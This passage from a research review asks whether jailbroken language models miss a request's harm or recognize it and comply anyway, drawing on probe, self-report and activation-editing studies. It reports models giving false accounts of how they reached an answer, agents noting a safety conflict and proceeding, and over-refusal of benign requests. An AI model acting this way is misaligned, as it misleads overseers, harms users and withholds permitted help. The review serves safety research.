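They then asked the model variations on the question "What is the assistant thinking about right now?", either as a continuation of the jailbroken conversation or by having the model read a transcript and describe what had happened. They ran both versions with the harmful answer visible and with it removed.

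On an attack that presents the request as part of a dream, the model identified the harmful action less than 30 percent of the time in every version. Even these figures are on the high side, because the results depended on wording and the researchers kept the best of three wordings for each method and attack.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacks confuse the model so much that it often can't recognize what it did. However, they also trained a tool that compresses the model's hidden states into a short list of concepts and answers questions from that list. Using only hidden states from the prompt, the tool identified the harmful action in 50 percent of the dream cases. The hidden states seem to have contained information about the action that the model often didn't report when asked. But the part of the tool that answers questions is a retrained copy of Llama, so it may have inferred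 the action from clues the original model didn't use.

Neither figure directly measures whether the model judged the request harmful. A reply counted as aware if it identified the action, even if it didn't call the action harmful. Some other replies gave more instructions or refused to answer the question, but neither kind of reply means the model considered the request harmless.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether Llama would truthfully report how it had reached an answer. They asked it for prime numbers it hadn't memorized, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, Llama tended to make up a clever method instead of mentioning the hint. Tools that read its hidden states revealed the hint more often. The word "top-secret" may have made Llama less likely to mention the hint, but the result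 still shows that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be false.

The wording of a self-classification question matters for the same reason. "Is this request harmful?" asks for a judgment, while "Did you realize it was harmful?" asks the model to report on its earlier processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training text contains many examples of introspection, so a model can imitate it without access to its own states. To test for real access, the study added concepts to models' hidden states and checked whether their self-reports changed to match. It found a limited ability to introspect, with a success rate that Huang and colleagues give as about 20 percent for Claude Opus 4. Answering "no" to "Did you realize it was harmful?" is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognize the harm.

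### Judging a jailbreak harmful and answering it

In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 500 harmful requests disguised by a short jailbreak. Each model responded to the requests and also judged whether they were harmful. Qwen2.5-72B judged all of them harmful but answered 79 percent of them.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model recognized the harm and complied anyway, because the 500 prompts included no harmless requests in the same disguise. A model that flagged the disguise itself would also have scored 100 percent. The model was also told to look for harm in the judging task, but not in the jailbreak.

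Ding and colleagues then tested two smaller models on two collections of harmful requests, using four attacks on each. The last column of the table is the share of successful attacks in which the model judged the request harmful.

| Model and collection | Attacks that succeeded | Succeeded although judged harmful | Share of successes judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 34% | 21% | 62% |
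| Llama-3.1-8B, MaliciousInstruct | 28% | 23% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 81% | 62% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 51% | 28% | 55% |

In every row, the model judged the request harmful in more than half of the successful attacks. The share was higher for Qwen on AdvBench but higher for Llama on MaliciousInstruct, so neither model is consistently more prone to disregard. Two of the four attacks also differed between the collections.

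Models sometimes made the opposite error. On AdvBench, Llama judged 15 percent of the disguised requests harmless but did not answer them harmfully. It may have misunderstood these requests both when judging them and when answering them, or it may have detected harm that it didn't report in its judgment.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether training a model to recognize harmful requests makes it refuse them. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,520 examples of harmful requests with correct judgments did little to make it refuse such requests. The average success rate of attacks on MaliciousInstruct fell from 51 to 46 percent, and the success rate of CodeAttack rose from 72 to 80 percent.

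A different kind of training connected the models' judgments to their replies by rewarding safe replies to requests they judged harmful and penalizing harmful replies. Attack success on AdvBench fell to zero for both models, while refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by four percentage points. The models' judgments contained enough information to teach them to refuse, which would be surprising if they had been unable to recognize most of the harmful requests. But the training used the same four attacks as the evaluation, and ordinary refusal training also reduced attack success, to 4 percent for Llama and 6 percent for Qwen.

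### Models retrained to comply

Kabir and Tiganj asked their altered models to rate harmful requests in a fresh context instead of answering them. To avoid formatting problems, the researchers gave each possible rating a letter and read the models' probabilities for those letters.

The ratings stayed close to those of the original models after reinforcement learning but fell sharply after training on harmful answers. Kabir and Tiganj also tested a third method, removing a refusal direction from the model's weights. After this edit, Llama's ratings stayed near the maximum, while Qwen's fell somewhat.

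The results for reinforcement learning and for the edited Llama are consistent with disregard, since the models still called requests harmful even though they would answer them. But the test used only harmful requests, so a model that gave every request the highest rating would have passed. This is a particular concern for the reinforcement-learning models, which had become extremely agreeable. When asked about things that don't exist, the Qwen version accepted the false premise 98.8 percent of the time and the Llama version 97.0 percent.

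It is also unclear whether the models trained on harmful answers had lost the ability to recognize harm, because they had become much worse at many other tasks too. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9 to 2.4 percent, and Qwen's score on following instructions fell from 68.9 to 24.9 percent. Models this damaged might fail to choose the right letter even if they still recognized the harm. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the two kinds of training used different settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 100 times higher for training on harmful answers.

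Kabir and Tiganj's reminder to reflect on safety provides a second test. On Qwen, its effects match the ratings. On Llama, it lowered harmfulness about equally after both kinds of training, so Kabir and Tiganj's description of models trained on harmful answers as barely sensitive to the reminder is true only of Qwen.

The Llama version trained on harmful answers therefore failed the rating test but responded to the reminder. The model may still have recognized harmful requests even though its ratings didn't show it, or the reminder may have prompted a judgment it wouldn't otherwise make. It's also possible that a badly damaged model produces confused text when its instructions get longer, and that such text scores low for harmfulness.

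Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models about their own behaviour. The altered Qwen models generally said they were very likely to refuse harmful requests, but they answered almost all of them. Llama models, including the original, said they were more likely to comply than a typical assistant, but also rated themselves as likely to refuse. These general self-descriptions are much less informative than judgments of particular requests.

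### Understanding and refusal in STOU

In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that receive video from a user's camera, such as those in smart glasses. Their benchmark, STOU, pairs short first-person videos with 2,902 harmful spoken queries. They measured refusals in ten models and compared refusal with understanding in nine.

A model counted as understanding a query only if, besides calling it harmful, it could identify what the user wanted to do, who could be harmed, how the harm would happen and what would result. These were asked as separate questions, and a judge model compared the answers with reference answers. To pass, the model being tested had to identify the right action and score at least 3 of 5 points on the harm. Any safe reply that withheld usable harmful help counted as a refusal.

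The table shows the percentage of queries in each combination.

| Model | Understood, answered | Understood, refused | Not understood, answered | Not understood, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 43.9 | 15.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 35.6 | 15.5 | 41.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 24.0 | 7.2 | 62.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 33.0 | 13.9 | 43.6 | 9.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
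| Baichuan 1.5 | 12.8 | 7.1 | 53.4 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.6 | 35.1 | 22.1 | 7.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.9 | 72.9 | 6.0 | 11.2 |

The nine models refused 50.2 percent of the queries they understood and 24.4 percent of the others, so they still answered about half of the queries they understood. The first figure depends heavily on Meta's Muse Spark, which understood and refused far more queries than the other models. Without it, the rates are about 40 and 23 percent.

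In the seven open models, about 31 percent of harmful answers were to requests the model recognized as harmful. The share was about 62 percent in both Gemini 3 Flash and Muse Spark. This may be because more capable models misread fewer queries, so a larger share of their remaining failures are failures to refuse.

The strict definition probably exaggerates recognition failure. VITA-1.5 identified the intended action in only 33.7 percent of cases, so it often misunderstood the query, which is a different failure from not recognizing harm. Other models may have detected that a query was harmful without being able to explain the harm. For example, Baichuan briefly refused a request for help with secretly recording someone but later judged the same request harmless.

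A model can also understand a request's consequences but apply a different standard of harm. Gemini 3 Flash understood 84.4 percent of queries that could harm another person in view, but only 46.8 percent of those that could harm the user. Across the models, the most common error on queries that could harm the user was judging them entirely harmless. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat risks to the user as a personal choice.

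STOU used no jailbreaks, and its models answered the questions about harm separately from the original query. It shows that models' refusals often don't match their understanding of harm in ordinary use, but not whether a long context increases the mismatch.

### Answers that acknowledge the harm

Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the harmful answer itself, without questioning the model afterward. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) developed labels for this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They labeled an answer that gave usable harmful help "acknowledged harmful compliance" if it explicitly acknowledged the harm and "unacknowledged harmful compliance" if it did not. An answer that gave such help counted as compliance even if it included a warning.

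One study tested three Qwen3.5 models on 296 harmful requests, first alone and then with added text that praised the model or appealed to its loyalty and urged it to comply. The largest model refused 88.9 percent of the plain requests and 91.9 percent of those with the added text. After training on sycophantic answers, it refused 80.4 percent of the plain requests and 64.2 percent of those with the added text.

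The published results combine the two labels into one rate, so they don't show how many of the additional harmful answers acknowledged the harm. If most did, that would suggest the trained model still recognized the harm but gave in to the user. Wang, Zou and Wu caution that the labels describe what an answer contains and don't measure internal recognition. They treat the idea that models recognize harm but comply to please the user as an untested hypothesis.

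The timing of an acknowledgment also matters, because a disclaimer at the end of an answer could be a response to harmful text the model has just written. Yong and Bach labelled sentences in a model's written reasoning, before its final answer, where it clearly understood that a request was harmful but rationalized helping.

### Why the answers can mislead

The most basic problem with asking a model about harm after it has complied is that the question can prompt a judgment the model had not made earlier, as the reminder in Fu and colleagues' long-context tests may have done. To check for this, researchers would need to compare the model's answer with a reading of its hidden states from before the question.

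A jailbroken context can also bias a model's answer. After hundreds of examples of an assistant complying, a model might answer the harmful request again or say whatever seems most agreeable. It might also defend the answer it has just given. Neutral labels, such as the letters Kabir and Tiganj used, make a model less likely to choose a word because it sounds agreeable. The reply inversion task goes further by making "No" mean that a request is harmless.

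A test that asks models whether a request was harmful should count refusals to answer separately, since a model that declines to discuss a request hasn't called it harmless. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) made a similar distinction when it asked models whether their last response had contained false statements or left out key facts. It sorted the replies into admissions, denials and refusals to evaluate the response.

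Whether a model identifies its own output as harmful can depend on how it is asked. In an example from *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024), Claude 2.1 had produced a list of violent threats. Asked to classify the text, it replied that it didn't have enough context to judge, but it refused to repeat the text because the content was harmful. A classification test alone would not have shown that the model could recognize the harm.

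Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, can separate a reluctance to say "yes" from an inability to tell harmful and harmless requests apart. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model calls harmful, and F the share of harmless requests that it calls harmful. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then

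d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here d′ measures how well the model separates the two groups, and c measures its bias against answering "yes". The table shows three invented cases.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests asked alone | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Late in a jailbreak, more reluctant | 50% | 0.5% | 2.58 | 1.29 |
| Late in a jailbreak, unable to tell | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

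In both late cases, the model calls only half the harmful requests harmful. In the first, it still separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but in the second it does no better than chance. Researchers who tested only harmful requests couldn't distinguish the two cases.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to refusals. It found that system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, changed how readily models refused more than how well refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. Refusals don't directly measure recognition, as the study notes, but a long jailbreak could change a model's answers about harm in the same way.

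A model can also answer "yes" because it reacts to alarming words, without assessing the request. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that models used as safety judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe advice in fields such as finance. The language and style of a text also affected their consistency. In an escalation, the harm may be spread over mild messages that lack obvious cues, so a model could miss it.

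Many-shot prompts are full of openly harmful text, so a model asked whether the last request is harmful might answer "yes" because of the earlier examples. Researchers can check for this by putting a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, after the same examples. If the model calls that request harmful too, its "yes" to the harmful request doesn't show that it recognized the harm in that request.

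## How can recognition failure be told from disregard?

A model must complete several steps to refuse a harmful request, and a jailbreak could interrupt any of them. Probes and self-classification test different steps, so they can give conflicting results for the same answer.

| Step | What it requires | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Hidden states separate harmful from harmless requests in the same context | Even a refitted probe can't separate them |
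| Reportable | The model calls the request harmful when asked in that context | A probe works, but the model says the request is harmless |
| Used | The signal affects whether the model answers | Removing or strengthening the signal doesn't change the answer |
| Refusal | That effect is strong enough to stop the answer | The signal pushes toward refusal, but the model still complies |

A model fails to recognize a harmful request when it has no signal that the request is harmful. It disregards the harm when it still has the signal that makes it refuse the same request asked alone, but in the long context that signal has too little effect or none. A model may use a harmfulness signal without being able to report it.

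Neither recognition failure nor disregard describes a case where a probe can read a signal of harm that the model never uses in any context. The hidden states encode the harm, but that information could not have made the model refuse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such unused information in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' hidden states did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states flipped the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

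A probe may also identify a request as harmful when the model hasn't. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input determines a model's hidden states, so they can't contain information that wasn't in the text. If a state preserves the words of a request, a powerful probe could work out from them that the request is harmful. Researchers can check for this by removing the information the probe reads from the hidden states and testing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work that did this and found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the model depends on that property.

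### A judgment can be missing when the model acts

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these steps separately, without jailbreaks, in agents that operate a computer for a user. In one task, an email asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session takes place in a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent can notice the danger only by combining the two pages.

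The researchers also showed the pages to the models outside the task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of matched harmless ones. As agents, they still carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harmful tasks. They had answered "stop" for 81 to 89 percent of the harmful tasks they carried out.

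A judgment made in a fresh context can make a recognition failure look like disregard. The result changed when the researchers paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final confirmation and asked whether the action should go ahead. The model said to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the client's condition was in the booking site's own record, but in only 2 to 14 percent when it had read the condition in an email several screens earlier. The agent's input included its earlier replies but only the two previous screenshots, so the email itself was probably no longer included.

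Other runs are better candidates for disregard. In 81 to 87 percent of its harmful runs, a later DeepSeek version wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway.

### Combining a probe with the model's own judgment

The next table covers cases where the model answered a harmful request. Researchers would read the harmfulness signal before the answer begins, then ask the model to classify the request in a copy of the conversation. Both tests need the controls described earlier, including harmless requests in the same context.

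| Harmfulness signal | Does the model call the request harmful? | Diagnosis supported | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | Disregard | The model doesn't use the signal, and the question prompted a new judgment |
| Present | No | Unclear, since the signal may be unused or the model may use it without reporting it | The context biased the model toward "no" |
| Absent | Yes | Recognition failure, with the question prompting a judgment the model hadn't made | The probe missed the signal |
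| Absent | No | Recognition failure | The context disrupted both tests |

When the signal is absent but the model can still judge harm if asked, a reminder to check for harm should help, as it did in Fu and colleagues' tests. The signal varies in strength, so for some requests it will be neither clearly present nor clearly absent.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, scores recognition and refusal separately using only the model's response. A response shows recognition if it names, describes or warns about the hazard, whether or not the model then helps. This method also works for commercial models. However, a model that complies without comment is counted as having missed the harm, even if its hidden states encoded it.

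Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use two internal scores instead. Their recognition score comes from harmfulness probes on the output of attention steps. Their refusal score measures how much the small network in each layer shifts the model toward words that begin a refusal. At any point, the balance between refusing and complying is

R = log(Σ e^z over refusal words) − log(Σ e^z over compliance words)

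where z is the score the model would give each word. The refusal score is the average change in R across selected layers. If one of these networks moves the odds of a refusal word from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, it adds log 4, or about 1.39.

In three models, the ReNeLLM attack, which embeds the request in another task, produced the lowest recognition scores and fairly low refusal scores. This fits recognition failure. With PAIR, which rewords the request, recognition was higher but refusal was still weak, which fits disregard.

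### Restoring the signal or repairing its link to refusal

Interventions give stronger evidence of which step failed. If restoring the harmfulness signal late in a long context makes the model refuse harmful requests again while still answering harmless ones, the model had failed to recognize the harm or had recognized it too weakly. If the signal is already intact and refusal returns only when researchers repair its effect on later processing, the failure came after recognition.

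The size of the edit matters. In a toy model, let s be the strength of the harmfulness signal, g the strength of its link to refusal, and b the pressure to keep answering. The language model refuses when gs > b.

| Situation | s | g | b | No edit | s set to 1 | s set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request asked alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Weaker signal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
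| Weaker link | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Stronger pressure to answer | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

Returning the model's internal harmfulness signal to its normal level of 1 restores refusal only if the signal was weak. Raising it to 3 restores refusal in every case, so the stronger edit can't be used to tell recognition failure from disregard.

Researchers could find the normal level by running the same request alone. Let h be the hidden state at the end of the request in the long context, h₀ the state when the request stands alone, and u the harmfulness direction scaled to length 1. The edit is

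h′ = h + [(h₀ − h) · u] u

If h = (1, 5), h₀ = (4, 2) and u = (1, 0), then h′ = (4, 5), so only the harmfulness part changes. For a harmless request, the same edit copies a harmless value, so it shouldn't cause a refusal. Kwon instead added one fixed direction to every request, which may explain why that edit made the model refuse so many benign ones. Copying the value assumes that u still represents harmfulness in the long context, which researchers would need to check against a refitted probe.

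Restoring the recognition signal may also produce a response other than refusal. When *Knowing without Acting* strengthened recognition on ambiguous requests, Mistral and Qwen refused most of the requests they then recognized as harmful, but Llama-3.1-8B mostly answered with a warning. Researchers should therefore count warnings separately.

Weng and colleagues tested the link between recognition and refusal. They changed the output of earlier attention steps, which shifted the balance between refusal and compliance words. They then restored the original outputs of the small networks in later layers. This removed much more of the shift than restoring the outputs of later attention steps, so those networks seem to carry part of the effect of recognition on refusal.

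### The Safety Relay study

The closest worked example is a study of roleplay jailbreaks by Chowdhury and colleagues. They use "safety relay" for the proposed link from a model's internal distinction between harmful and benign requests to its refusal. They put 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench into four roleplays and tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without the roleplays, the models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 percent of requests, depending on the model and collection. With the roleplays, they refused at most 10.4 percent on average.

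The table shows how much of the normal difference between harmful and benign requests remained during the roleplays. A score of 1 means all of it remained. The scores are for AdvBench requests and cover the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Start of reply, refusal lost | Start of reply, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
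| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The scores at the request were similar whether or not the model refused, so the small drop there doesn't explain which attacks worked. The scores at the template tokens that start the reply were much lower when the model didn't refuse. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, never refused during the roleplays, so this comparison wasn't possible for it.

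This score multiplies the size of the remaining difference, relative to normal, by its cosine similarity with the normal direction. In Llama, the difference at the start of the reply had shrunk to 29 percent of its normal size and rotated away from the normal direction, with a cosine of 0.47. The difference at the request kept 99 percent of its size, with a cosine of 0.81.

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the hidden states at the start of the reply to add back the missing difference between harmful and benign requests. With the best settings, Llama refused every harmful request that the roleplay had got it to answer. On Qwen3, the same kind of edit raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points in one roleplay but only 0.2 in another. When the reverse edit removed this difference in plain harmful requests, models failed to refuse up to 96.8 percent of them.

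These figures are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests. They also added the missing difference back only to harmful requests, so this experiment can't show whether the repair was selective.

Later tests used 258 set-aside requests, most of which had appeared in earlier analyses. One edit reversed the average effect of the text that frames the request as part of a scenario. It cut harmful answers by 54.5 percentage points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but it also raised refusals of matched benign requests by 33.5 and 87.4 points. The edit therefore restored refusal, but not the models' ability to refuse only harmful requests.

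A narrower edit in Llama looked more selective. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads with their outputs for the same request without the scenario text. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points and refusals of harmful requests rose by 62.8, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4. However, the roleplay had already badly damaged the answers to benign requests. Before the edit, only 14.3 percent of them were useful, and 57.4 percent were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After the edit, the model still didn't help with most benign requests.

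The results fit disregard better than recognition failure, because the harmfulness signal stayed strong at the request and later edits restored refusal. But the researchers didn't edit the request's own hidden states, so they didn't test whether a stronger signal there would also have restored refusal. They also didn't show that their edits worked by restoring the difference they had measured. In a test of one possible pathway, returning a later group of heads to its original outputs didn't change the effect of an earlier edit.

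Part of the pattern may come from the order of the text. Each roleplay continued after the request, and later text can't change the request's hidden states. For Llama and Qwen, the plain requests also came with a short system prompt that the roleplays lacked. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern.

The researchers saw similar scores in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, in Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, and with automatically written roleplays. None of these tests used many-shot or escalation jailbreaks, where all the attack text comes before the final request.

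### How many answered requests kept the signal?

Averages like these don't show how often each failure occurs. Researchers could estimate that by applying a probe to individual requests and correcting for its errors.

In a hypothetical study, a probe flags 70 of 100 harmful requests that a model answered late in a long context. On short prompts, the probe flagged 90 percent of requests that had the harmfulness signal (its true positive rate) and 20 percent of those that didn't (its false positive rate). If p is the share of the 100 requests with the signal, then

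0.70 = 0.90p + 0.20(1 − p)

p = (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.71

An estimated 71 percent still had the signal. With only 100 requests, the 95 percent interval from sampling error alone is about 59 to 84 percent.

The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same in long contexts. The next table shows how the estimate changes if they aren't.

| True positive rate in long contexts | False positive rate in long contexts | Estimated share with the signal |
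|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 125% |

A many-shot prompt could raise the false positive rate if the probe responds to the harmful examples instead of the final request. If that rate were 0.50, the estimate would fall to half. An estimate of 125 percent is impossible, so it would mean that at least one assumed rate was wrong or that chance had distorted the count.

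Researchers can measure the false positive rate by placing harmless requests in the same long contexts. The true positive rate is harder to measure because they don't know which harmful requests kept the signal. They could use harmful requests that the model still refuses in the same context, but these may have stronger signals than the ones it answers. If so, the measured rate would be too high, and the estimated share of answered requests that kept the signal would be too low. Even an accurate estimate would include any requests whose signal the model never uses, so it wouldn't equal the share in which the model recognized the harm and disregarded it.

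### Does "disregard" imply a decision?

One objection to the word "disregard" is that it suggests a model considers a warning and chooses to set it aside. Some models' written reasoning does look like that. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a set of labels for written reasoning, has separate labels for noting a risk, deciding what to do about it, and giving a disclaimer before producing the harmful content. But these labels describe what a model writes, which may differ from what causes its answer.

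A competing explanation, which doesn't require the model to make a decision, is that it has a tendency to refuse and a tendency to continue the pattern in its context, and the stronger one determines the answer. This corresponds to b rising in the toy model above while the signal and its link stay the same.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) offers limited support for the idea that a model can give a harmful answer because of pressure to continue the text, rather than weaker recognition of harm. It found that steering a model toward harmless goals, such as a particular output format, could make the opening words of a refusal less likely. The tendency to continue the text could then lead the model into a harmful answer. But the steering also moved the hidden states of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones, so the two causes can occur together.

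The failure may not be specific to harm either. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of their safety limits with budget limits that appeared only on screen. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the budget limit in 100 percent of runs without reasoning and 92.6 percent with it, compared with 82.3 and 52.6 percent for the matching safety limits. The model used on-screen facts poorly in general, though somewhat better when they concerned safety, so disregard for safety does not fully explain its harmful actions.

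A similar control would help with many-shot jailbreaks. Researchers could give the model a harmless rule, such as never answering in rhyme, then show it hundreds of examples of an assistant breaking that rule. If the model gives up the harmless rule as readily as it gives up refusal, a general pressure to continue the pattern would explain both. Until someone runs that test, competing pressures seem the better default explanation for cases where the signal survives, because they don't require the model to override the signal in a separate step, though "disregard" is still a useful name for the outcome.

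### Consequences for training, monitoring and stated principles

A recognition failure calls for training on long contexts, while disregard calls for making recognition lead more reliably to refusal, as *HARC* tries to do.

Current training may mostly strengthen refusal rather than improve recognition of harm. Weng and colleagues compared 18 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Harmfulness was already readable before this training and did not become systematically easier to read afterward, while the push toward refusal words grew in all 18 models. These results come from short prompts, but they suggest that more of the same kind of refusal training might not fix a recognition failure in long contexts.

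A harmfulness signal can be useful for monitoring even if the model never acts on it. Kwon's monitor read this signal in a small model and caught every harmful prompt under attack with no false alarms, but that attack couldn't change the signal. If the signal disappears, developers need a separate classifier that reads the whole conversation.

When the cause is unknown, a monitor can use both kinds of signal. Weng and colleagues' Sentinel system uses their recognition and refusal scores to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. Across eight models, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks that had mostly worked before from 96.0 to 35.2 percent. On harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse, it cut the refusal rate from 88.7 to 55.7 percent. Adding a safety reminder to every prompt stopped slightly more attacks (30.5 percent succeeded) but left wrongful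 refusals at 85.2 percent.

The diagnosis also affects whether we can say that a model acts against its stated principles. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) calls it "hypocrisy" when a model identifies a harm but still gives guidance, and reports rates from 4 percent for trafficking to 79 percent for surveillance. The models gave this guidance when requests were framed operationally, and a model that recognizes a harm in one framing may not recognize it in another, as happened with many of the agents in *SEAM*. A model can also call surveillance harmful without having a principle against helping with every form of it.

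To support a charge of hypocrisy, an auditor would have to show that the model has a principle against helping with the particular request, recognized in the same conversation that the principle applied, and complied anyway. If the model failed to recognize the harm, it misapplied the principle rather than disregarding it.
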